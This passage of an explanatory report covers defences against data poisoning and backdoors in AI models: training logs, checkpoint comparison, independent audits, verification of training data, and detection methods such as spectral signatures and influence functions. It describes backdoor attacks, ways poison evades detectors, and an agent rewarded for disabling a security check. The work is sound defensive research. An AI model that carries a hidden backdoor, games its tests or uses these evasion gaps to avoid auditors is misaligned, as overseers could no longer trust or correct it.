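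Isolation is harder when the learner is an agent that must practise using websites or other online tools. Recorded copies of the sites can replace the real ones. They go out of date, but an attacker can't edit them during training.

### Saving checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Suppose the developer saves one every 5,000 steps and the log shows that a poisoned batch entered at step 43,000. They can return to the checkpoint from step 40,000, remove the batch and train again from there. Without the log, they would not know which checkpoints were clean and might have to start from the beginning.

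Frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training can be several times that. A developer might keep all recent checkpoints and fewer old ones. But someone may discover a backdoor long after release, so the developer should keep a few checkpoints from each stage for as long as the model is in use.

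Attackers can also change a checkpoint without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) summarises research in which editing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) planted a backdoor. No record of training data would show such a change. The attacker must be able to alter the stored parameters, so access rules for finished models should be at least as strict as those for the data.

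If a checkpoint is supposed to be identical to an earlier file, comparing their hashes reveals the edit. Fine-tuning also changes the hash, so after fine-tuning the developer has to compare the parameters themselves. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with the model it came from, before release and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes parameters broadly, whereas edits of this kind make large changes in a few places. An attacker who knew this might be able to spread the changes out. A Microsoft researcher quoted in the article says that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

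### Inputs that are easily forgotten

**Downloaded base models.** Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026), a Microsoft security report, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that worked in up to 96.2 percent of tests in *Kerkoporta*, a laboratory study of such models that shares three authors with the Microsoft report. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a team choosing by score would have picked a poisoned model. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

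A hash can confirm that the download is the file its publisher released, so the choice of publisher matters a great deal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest asking model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. This certificate is useful but limited, because a supplier who never checked the data could honestly say they knew of no problems.

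**Purchased post-training data.** Developers often buy the examples that teach a model to follow instructions or use tools. People tend to treat these datasets as less of a risk because they are much smaller than the text a model first learns from, but Souly and colleagues planted backdoors at this stage too. The buyer should keep the original delivery, hash it, and ask for a code that identifies the worker behind each example without revealing their name. If a worker turns out to be hostile, the buyer can then remove everything that person wrote. Any corrected version from the supplier should go through approval as a new dataset.

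**Model-generated data.** When one model writes training examples for another, the second can learn the first one's faults, sometimes through signals that human readers can't see. The log needs to include the generating model's version, instructions and settings, and a hash of its output. Forethought singles out data generated partway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model might use it to design innocent-looking examples. Forethought suggests using such data only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

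In reinforcement learning, changing one line of the scoring program can alter the reward for every answer without changing any dataset's hash. The program therefore needs the same hashing and two-person approval as the data. Some developers use a second model as the scorer, and its parameters need the same controls.

**Simulated tasks.** Agents practise in artificial settings, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and a test that checks the fix. If the test also passes when the agent switches off a security check, training may reward switching it off. Whoever writes the tasks and tests is therefore writing training signals, even though there may be no file called "labels". The developer should freeze the whole setting, including its software and any web pages it loads, and record the random numbers used to vary it.

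### How far the leading companies have got

Forethought describes three levels of protection, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Tamper-proof record of all training data | Nobody can swap the released model | Audits of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan C | No | No | Yes |

The note is about an extreme danger, a future model with a "secret loyalty" that covertly works to give one person or group power. It suggests that such attacks could become catastrophic only with much more capable AI, but the levels are useful for ordinary backdoors too. Under Plan C, an attacker can ignore the training data and replace the released model with one that nobody has audited. Plan B prevents that, but auditors have to look for a hidden behaviour without a record of the model's training data. According to the note, Plan B will probably prove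 insufficient in the end. Under Plan A, the company can filter the data before training, and auditors can search the data again when they find something odd in the model.

If a developer can't do everything at once, it makes sense to first control who can replace the released model, because even a perfect record of training data is useless if the public receives a different model. A small team working with a few fixed datasets should control releases and record its training data from the start, since recording the datasets' hashes takes little effort.

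In January 2026, in what Forethought labels a rough research note, the author suspected that the frontier companies were at Plan C, but gave no evidence about any particular company. Microsoft's advice in November 2026 to compare every checkpoint before release supports this but doesn't confirm it. The advice suggests that many organisations did not yet make these comparisons, but it was for organisations in general, not frontier developers. To tell which plan a particular company is at, an outsider would need to see its training log and find out how many people can replace a released model without a second person's consent.

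Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are similarly pessimistic in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They divide the defences into securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring the model in use to block harmful actions, and judge all four to be seriously underdeveloped. They doubt that market pressure alone will get this work funded, because customers notice an outage at once but may never notice a corrupted model.

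Their recommendations are for the US government. Intelligence agencies would test companies' infrastructure, while private security firms would try to poison frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security frameworks, a new centre would let companies and agencies share information about threats, and government research programmes would fund better detection. The security tests seem the most useful in the short run because they would replace guesses about companies' defences with evidence, but they would depend on companies giving the testers access.

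### What the closed setting leaves open

Freezing a source preserves whatever it contains when it is frozen. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned a backdoor from it. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the case rests partly on the attacker's own word. If it happened as described, hashing would not have helped, because the text was already in the repositories when DeepSeek collected them.

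The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it. They also suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which makes attacks harder but discards rare material. They propose adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but experiments that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025 suggest this is a weak defence against backdoors.

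Insiders with approval rights are a problem at every step. Two-person approval stops one dishonest employee, but not two who cooperate, or one who controls a colleague's account. An administrator may be able to bypass the approval system. The log ties each approval to a name, so an investigator can later find everything that person approved. This may deter dishonest employees, though much less if they plan to leave the country.

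Malicious content can also carry a valid signature, because a signature proves only that somebody used a particular key on a particular file. An attacker who steals the key, or takes over the automated system that signs new releases, can put a valid signature on a poisoned dataset. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that signatures, hashes and records of origin improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. The malicious packages that Kovacs describes appeared under the official package name, so checking the name would not have helped. One simple precaution is to wait a week or two before approving any new release, which gives other users time to discover problems. Urgent security repairs can't always wait that long, so somebody has to decide which ones to let through early.

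## Arranging an independent audit

The developer operates the hashes, logs and approval rules described above, so everyone else has to trust the developer that they worked. An independent auditor can replace some of that trust with evidence, but only if the auditor is free to report unfavorable findings and can check whether the data they receive are the data that trained the model.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

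The people who trained a model are badly placed to check it for poisoning. They chose the sources and wrote the filters, so an attack that got past them once may well get past them again. They also have a deadline, and finding a poisoned batch a week before release would mean training the model again. An attacker on the team would also be helping to carry out the check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that make the most capable AI models, gives an example from aviation. The US regulator had delegated to Boeing the certification of 96 percent of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management.

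Hiring an outside firm does not solve the problem if the developer can pick a lenient one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies "opinion-shop" in this way, which pushes auditors to compete on leniency. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still be lenient to keep the contract next year. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, and missed the fraud that led to the collapse of both companies.

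It is therefore better for someone with no stake in the release date, such as a board committee, a large customer or an insurer, to choose the auditor. In financial auditing, a common warning sign is a single client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that, because there are so few frontier companies. They suggest that the money could come instead from insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

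The developer will usually keep the right to end the contract, so the auditor should have the right to tell whoever relies on the audit that it ended early, and why. Otherwise a developer can dismiss an auditor who is about to find a problem and hire another.

Before anyone knows the result, the contract should also settle what the auditor may publish. The developer can reasonably correct factual errors and remove trade secrets or a working backdoor trigger, but it should not be able to change the conclusion or hide what it refused to show the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

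### An internal team, a hired firm or a public body

A separate team inside the company can see everything without raising secrecy problems, and it can check every training run. But the executives who want the model released also decide the team's budget and promotions. Brundage and colleagues do not count such teams as independent. An internal team is still useful for routine checks, preferably if it reports to the board rather than the head of training.

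A hired firm has specialist skills and can compare several companies, but it depends on its clients for income and often for access. There are also few such firms. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026.

A public body doesn't need the developer's money, and it may have legal powers and secret intelligence about attackers. Governments struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, although Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. A supervisory body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

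The authors have a stake in their preference for private auditors. Several work for organisations that carry out such assessments, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for them. Still, the arrangement resembles the one in finance, where public inspectors have repeatedly caught private auditors doing superficial checks. Most developers could sensibly start with an internal team that checks every run and an outside firm that audits any release that could do serious harm.

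### What each level of access allows

An auditor's conclusions can't go further than the access behind them.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | How it behaves on the inputs tried | Untried triggers, and the source of any fault |
| A random sample of the data | A limit on the share of recognisably bad items | Attacks that use few items |
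| All the data | Whether it contains any pattern the auditor can search for | Whether the developer trained on this data |
| Logs and code as well | Whether the records agree, and what the filters and reward programs do | A consistent forgery |
| The model before and after training | Which behaviours appeared during this training | Which items caused them |
| Checkpoints, with the means to re-run training | Whether the declared data produce the recorded changes | Small additions in stretches nobody re-ran |

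The auditor has to draw the sample of training data. If the developer draws it, even an honest employee may leave out the messy files, where poisoned data is easiest to hide. The model from before training matters most when the developer started with someone else's model, which may already have contained a backdoor.

### Why querying the model is not enough

Security researchers use *black-box* access to mean that an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for everything around the model, including training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

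Auditors cannot test every possible input because there are far too many. They have to guess which ones matter, and they are unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with access to the model's parameters can calculate which small change to an input would most increase a suspect behaviour, make that change and repeat. This reveals failures that people would be unlikely to find by chance. The auditor can also alter the model's internal state directly, which may expose a backdoor without the exact trigger. These methods are unreliable on the largest models, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the available tools fall short of what auditors need.

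For data poisoning, outside-the-box access is the more important addition, because an auditor with full access to the parameters still cannot see what the model learned from. Researchers found child abuse images in widely used datasets by examining the datasets. Querying a model trained on them might have produced disturbing output, but it would not have identified the files.

There is also a reasonable case for querying the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of audit evidence, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves and works for any kind of model. It also lists a lower risk of leaks as an advantage. Forethought suspects that querying would probably catch a secretly loyal model today, but that this could change as models get better at hiding secrets. The case for querying is compatible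 with the case for reading the training data, since an auditor who reads only the data would miss a backdoor that someone planted by editing the finished model.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or carry them to a competitor that uses the same audit firm. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law forbids the developer to share. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and they think some developers also fear what auditors would find.

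One option is for the developer to keep the data and run the auditor's programs on its own machines. The developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data in the same format as the real ones. The auditor uses these to write tests, and the developer runs the tests on the real model and data and returns the results. This suits searches for known patterns, but the auditor is likely to miss anything odd that nobody thought to search for, because they never read the real examples.

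The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on monitored computers that can't copy anything out. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms. Confidentiality agreements with real penalties cover what auditors remember. Casper and colleagues argue that the remaining risk of leaks is comparable to the risk from the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

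These measures address the objection about leaks better than the one about privacy, because an auditor in a secure room still reads other people's messages. The developer can remove names first, or show the auditor only the private items that an automatic search has flagged. The auditor's tests also need protection, because if the developer can see which files the auditor opens, an insider can learn what to hide next time.

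Some newer methods try to allow scrutiny while preserving secrecy. Hardware enclaves are sealed areas of a chip that keep each side's material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tested them for evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in public use. Another method, the *zero-knowledge proof*, lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data and check the answers.

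### What auditors of frontier models see

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received the training data of frontier models. Most had the same access as ordinary users, and they seldom had more than a few weeks to do their work. Confidential contracts set the terms of that work, and some developers did not name their evaluators.

Independent auditing showed signs of improvement. METR read the unredacted version of one safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. In December 2025, METR, RAND and other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits payment that depends on the findings.

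Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers of an audit know how far to rely on it.

- Level 1 takes a few weeks or months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor queries several versions of the model and otherwise relies mostly on the company's statements.
- Level 2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor also gets parts of the training data and samples of the logs.
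- Level 3 is a relationship of several years, with all the training data, full access to the models and cryptographic records of training.
- Level 4 is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors, with tamper-evident logs throughout its systems and inspections at short notice.

They recommended Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 soon for the most advanced, but considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. This programme is weak against poisoning, because a Level 1 audit involves no training data and a Level 2 auditor assumes that the parts they see are representative. A few hundred poisoned documents would probably escape both. A customer worried about poisoning should ask what training data the auditor saw, because the auditor of an "independently audited" system may have seen none.

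The law adds some pressure to arrange an audit. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Some people have read the code and the AI Act as implying a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

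### Checking that the data shown are the data used

A developer could show the auditor a clean dataset and train on another. Giving the auditor the dataset's hash before training prevents the developer from swapping the files later, but doesn't prove that the training program used those files and no others.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a procedure to test this. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the two proceed as follows.

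1. Before training, the developer hashes every item, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result. This last hash is the *seed*. A public program uses it to generate the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character of one item changes both completely, so a developer who wanted to substitute a false dataset afterwards would have to find one by trial and error that happened to lead to the same model.

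2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which divided the run into 18 segments.

3. The auditor recomputes the seed, confirms that it gives the recorded starting parameters, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model under audit.

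4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint came from the data claimed for it. A model briefly fits the items it has just seen better than other items. For an item d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

   M(d, W) = (average error on items kept out of training) − (error on d)

M should rise most at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the developer invented the checkpoint, there is no such rise. Testing 1 percent of each segment's items is enough to see the pattern.

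5. The auditor lists segments that look wrong, for instance because the parameters moved unusually far, and adds a few at random.

6. The auditor re-runs the listed segments from their starting checkpoints and compares the results with the recorded ones. Rounding differences in the hardware mean that they never match exactly, so the auditor allows a small tolerance.

The tests done before any re-running use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the training did. In a training run with 18 segments, each segment the auditor re-runs adds another 5.6 percent.

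The procedure caught a developer who joined the end of one run to the beginning of another, a trick that can hide undisclosed early training. It also caught invented checkpoints and skipped data. Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because step 4 works only on items the auditor knows about. Re-running a segment revealed added data when Choi and colleagues mixed in 5 percent computer code or 50 percent more ordinary text. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected, and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

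Choi and colleagues trained their model for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. The 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues poisoned their largest model came to about 420,000 tokens, which would fit into one of those steps. That is less than 0.1 percent of one segment, while the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5 percent. Even an auditor who happened to re-run the right segment might see a difference too small to tell from rounding.

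The procedure also needs the data to exist before training, so it does not cover open learning or reinforcement learning. It can cover gated learning if the developer calculates a new seed for each approved batch and the batches are large.

### Later methods, and what still escapes

Several later designs require the developer to commit to the checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the auditor will re-run. Otherwise the developer could train honestly in those segments and cheat in the rest. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash covering the checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain, determines the segments. The developer can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage. *OVIG* (2026) also fixes the start and end of every segment before the random selection.

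A less demanding design leaves out the re-running. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the auditor recomputes the dataset's hash, follows the chain of log entries, compares the first and last parameters with the expected ones, and looks for contradictions in the recorded test results. This would catch careless record-keeping or later tampering, but a developer who forged the whole log consistently from the start could pass.

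*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a much finer check. The software records a short fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update, then picks 1 percent of updates at random and repeats them on the spot. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected additions that the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues missed. Training the 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long with the checks. The method depends on a checking program that runs on the developer's own machines, disguised so that the developer can't alter or imitate it. Liu and Sharma state that they assume this protection holds, but a determined developer would attack it first.

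Liu and Sharma's tests also spread the undeclared data evenly through training, which favours random checks. If an attacker tampers with k updates and the software repeats a random 1 percent of all updates, the chance of catching at least one tampered update is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 92 percent for 250 tampered updates, but just under 5 percent for five. An attacker who could concentrate the poison in a handful of updates would therefore usually escape detection, though Liu and Sharma did not test whether such concentrated poison still works.

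Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle verify every update without revealing the data, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. Fine-tuning is a more realistic use because it involves much less training. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting model and the settings, along with proofs that the training followed them. Such a proof would show that the developer used the declared data, but not whether the data were poisoned.

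### How many items to read

Suppose a dataset has N items, k of them bad, and the auditor picks items at random. The chance that one pick is harmless is 1 − k/N, and the chance that n picks are all harmless is that number multiplied by itself n times. So

chance of finding at least one bad item = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs (1 − k/N)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

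n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − k/N) ≈ 3N/k

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when bad items are rare, ln(1 − k/N) is about −k/N. The formula allows the auditor to pick the same item twice, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of the dataset.

If 1 percent of the items are bad, the auditor needs to read about 300 to be likely to find one, whether the dataset has a hundred thousand items or a billion. If 250 documents out of 200 million are bad, the auditor needs to read about 2.4 million, which takes 40,000 hours at a minute each. Reading only 300 of the 200 million would give about one chance in 2,700 of finding a bad one.

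By the same calculation, an auditor who reads a sample of 300 items and finds nothing bad can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 1 percent of the dataset is bad. A dataset of 200 million documents could still contain almost 2 million bad ones.

Records of where the data came from can reduce how much the auditor has to read. If the auditor suspects a supplier that provided 100,000 documents, and all 250 bad documents are among them, reading about 1,200 of that supplier's documents gives the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad document.

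These figures assume that the reader recognises every bad item. If the reader recognises each one only with probability r, then rk replaces k, and the sample has to grow to about 3N/(rk). If r is 0.1, the auditor needs 3,000 items in the first case and about 24 million in the second. A colleague can estimate r by adding known hostile items to the sample and counting how many the reader catches, though the estimate covers only the kinds of attack the colleague thought of.

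The formula also counts each bad item as an independent chance of detection. But an attacker may have disguised all 250 documents the same way, and a reader who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. A larger sample then adds almost nothing, and the auditor needs a different way to examine the items.

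## Examining the training inputs

Auditors can look for hostile training items in several ways, which take anywhere from almost no computing time to weeks of it. Fast methods can cover a whole dataset, so it makes sense to run them first and keep the slow ones for a suspicious part of the data or a model that has already misbehaved. Every method relies on some irregularity in the data or the model, and an attacker who avoids that irregularity evades detection by that method.

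### Rules and filters for single items

A rule checks each item for a known fault. An auditor might search for web addresses on a blocklist, invisible characters, text addressed to an AI system, or code that switches off a security check. The rules don't need a trained model, and the auditor can see which rule an item matched.

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested this approach on poisoned data that contained no trigger. Each training example paired a description of a programming task with code that performed it. The poisoned examples kept the original description but replaced the secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Improta scanned 1,200 examples with Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns. When 60 of the examples were poisoned, Semgrep caught 35 of them and also flagged 80 harmless examples. On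 a clean version of the set, it flagged 91 examples.

When Improta raised the poisoned share of the dataset from 5 to 20 percent, Semgrep still caught about 60 percent of the poison, but the share of its flags that were correct rose from 30 to 80 percent, mostly because there was more poison to find. A vendor who quoted the 80 percent figure would be describing results on a dataset with far more poison than most buyers have.

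Filters for harmful language can miss a harmful dataset, because an attacker can build one from items that each look innocent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation filter over the training data for eight attacks on language models. The filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The two with the most flags included material from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which the filter flags about 11 percent of items. In one of these two, the filter flagged none of the hostile items, which made up 1 percent of the dataset.

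Some filters look for odd words instead of harmful ones. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less predictable, since a backdoor's trigger is often a meaningless string inserted into an ordinary sentence. It normally cleans the questions that users send to a finished model, but an auditor could search training data the same way. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on 16 combinations of dataset and attack in *GradSentry*. The backdoor still worked more than 80 percent of the time in 11 of them, and the model answered ordinary questions less accurately in all 16. ONION was weakest when the trigger was a style of writing, which leaves no odd word to delete.

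### Duplicates and frequencies

An attacker often needs many items that teach the same thing, and repetition is easy to count. An auditor can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by splitting each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counting how many runs two documents share. A 200-word document contains 196 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters only five of them, so the copy still shares 191 with the original.

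The auditor can then count phrases in the training data and compare the counts with those in an older dataset or in ordinary text. The most useful finds are phrases that are common in the training data but rare elsewhere, and phrases that nearly always appear with the same label or answer. Counting separately for each supplier or account makes a small campaign easier to see.

These checks would probably have defeated some of the attacks that researchers use to test much more elaborate methods. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training answers in their experiments, and every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link. A list of the most common endings would have exposed them. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) used the same ungrammatical sentence for every poisoned summary in a dataset of program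 summaries. An elaborate method that succeeds on such data may do much worse against an attacker who varies the wording.

A search for repeated text can miss poisoned documents, because an attacker can use a language model to write 250 different versions of a document in minutes. Harmless data also contains repeated text, such as licence notices, greetings and standard refusals. In a dataset of 200 million documents, many harmless phrases appear 250 times, so the count alone would not have identified the trigger that Souly and colleagues used. But their trigger was always followed by gibberish, so a search for phrases that regularly come before unreadable text would have been much more likely to find it.

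### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a neural network turns an item into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. Items tend to have similar representations when their features affect the network's output in the same way. If a trigger strongly predicts the label an attacker chose, training tends to separate the representations of poisoned items from those of other items, even when the poisoned items look ordinary to a person.

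Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this difference to find poisoned images. The method has seven steps.

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the items with one label and record the representation R(i) of each item i at a late layer of the model.
3. Calculate the average m of these representations and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, gives this direction.
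5. Score each item by its distance from the average along that direction:

   score(i) = ((R(i) − m) · v)²

6. Assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned items, and remove 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The method works if the poison affects the variation more than ordinary differences between clean items do. Let ε be the poisoned share, d the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and σ² the largest variance within either group in any direction. The gap between the two averages adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line that joins them. Tran and colleagues prove that the highest scores separate the groups almost completely if

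d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Suppose σ is 1 and d is 8. If 10 percent of the items are poisoned, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 64, or about 5.8, to a variance of at most 1, so the direction of greatest variance points towards the poison. If 0.1 percent are poisoned, the gap adds only 0.06, and the direction will mostly reflect ordinary differences, such as the background of a photograph. To meet the condition, d has to be about 8 times σ when 10 percent of the items are poisoned, 24 times at 1 percent, and 77 times at 0.1 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test can succeed with a smaller gap. Even so, rare poison is much harder to find this way.

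Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst of their main results, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74 percent to 2 percent after retraining.

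This method also discards clean data. If one label has 250 poisoned images and the auditor guesses that number correctly, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten labels. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are harmless.

Attackers soon found ways to reduce the gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers gave the spectral test an advantage by applying it directly to the affected label, where 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The test flagged 135 images, but in most experiments none of them was poisoned.

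### Recent outlier tests

Later researchers adapted spectral signatures to models that write or describe code, and usually scored items along ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings in each of nine scenarios, which combined three kinds of trigger with three shares of poisoned data. The usual settings were not the best in six of the nine. In one scenario, where 5 percent of the data was poisoned, the backdoor still worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4 percent of the time with the best ones. In another, no setting brought the backdoor's success rate below 99 percent.

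The best number of directions to score along depended on how much of the data was poisoned. When 1 percent was poisoned, using ten or more directions cut the average attack success rate to 11 percent, compared with 98 percent for three or fewer. At higher shares, fewer directions worked slightly better. An auditor therefore can't tell how many directions to use without knowing the poisoned share.

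Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. When 5 or 10 percent of the data was poisoned, the two were almost unrelated. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, but a high share didn't guarantee that the backdoor was gone. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, one backdoor worked every time even though more than 99.9 percent of the remaining data was clean. They measured the backdoors' success only on poisoned items that the detection test had missed, so some of their percentages may be based on very few items.

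Poison without a trigger is even harder to detect. In Improta's experiments, spectral signatures worked best when 20 percent of the data was poisoned, but even then the method found only a quarter of the poison, and half the examples it flagged were clean. Improta also tested *activation clustering*, which sorts representations into two groups and treats one as suspicious. On data with no poison, it wrongly flagged from about 1 percent to 61 percent of examples, depending on the model and settings. The models were small by current standards and the dataset had only 1,200 examples, so larger models might separate the poison better.

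Zhao and colleagues score each item by itself, which avoids having to guess the poisoned share. They calculate how training on the item would change the model's last layer, and measure how evenly that change spreads over its 16 strongest directions. If p(j) is the share in direction j, the score is

H = −Σ p(j) log p(j) / log 16

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. The proposed explanation for the higher scores of poisoned items is that the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from them. The method sets the cut-off automatically from the gap between the low and high scores, and uses a preset value if there is no clear gap.

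The method caught all the poison in all 16 tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. At 20 to 50 milliseconds an item, it could score a million items in 6 to 14 hours. But on one dataset, WebQA, more than 40 percent of the flagged items were harmless, even though a tenth of the data was poisoned. These attacks are also fairly easy to detect because the poisoned items share an invitation to click a link. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, a problem discussed in the next section.

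### Tracing bad behaviour to training items

An auditor who has already seen a model misbehave can work backwards. *Influence functions* estimate how much a particular output would change if one training item had counted for slightly more or less. The auditor could measure this directly by retraining the model without each item in turn, but a million items would mean a million training runs. The estimate is

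influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training item and φ measures the bad behaviour, for example as the probability of a particular harmful answer. ∇φ is the direction of parameter change that would most strengthen that behaviour, and ∇L(z) is the direction that would most increase the model's error on z. H, which was a score in the previous formula, is a matrix here. It describes how the slope of the error changes as the parameters move, and so corrects for some parameters shifting more easily than others. A positive result means giving z more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

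The auditor ranks the training items by their influence on the behaviour, reads those at the top, removes them and retrains the model to see whether the behaviour weakens. Retraining matters because a high influence score is only a prediction that an item contributes to the behaviour.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran this check on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Half of each training set was ordinary and half was bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Training on these sets made the models behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Removing the highest-ranked items reduced the bad behaviour, and training on those items alone increased it. These results show that the rankings pick out items that affect the behaviour, but finding the worst items in a set that is half bad is much easier than finding 250 bad items among millions.

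Influence functions also tend to find items with similar wording rather than similar intent. When Kowal and colleagues traced an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, the standard method returned training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. To avoid this, they replaced the single answer with a *concept vector*, a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. The top results were then about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories, and mostly came from the bad half of the data.

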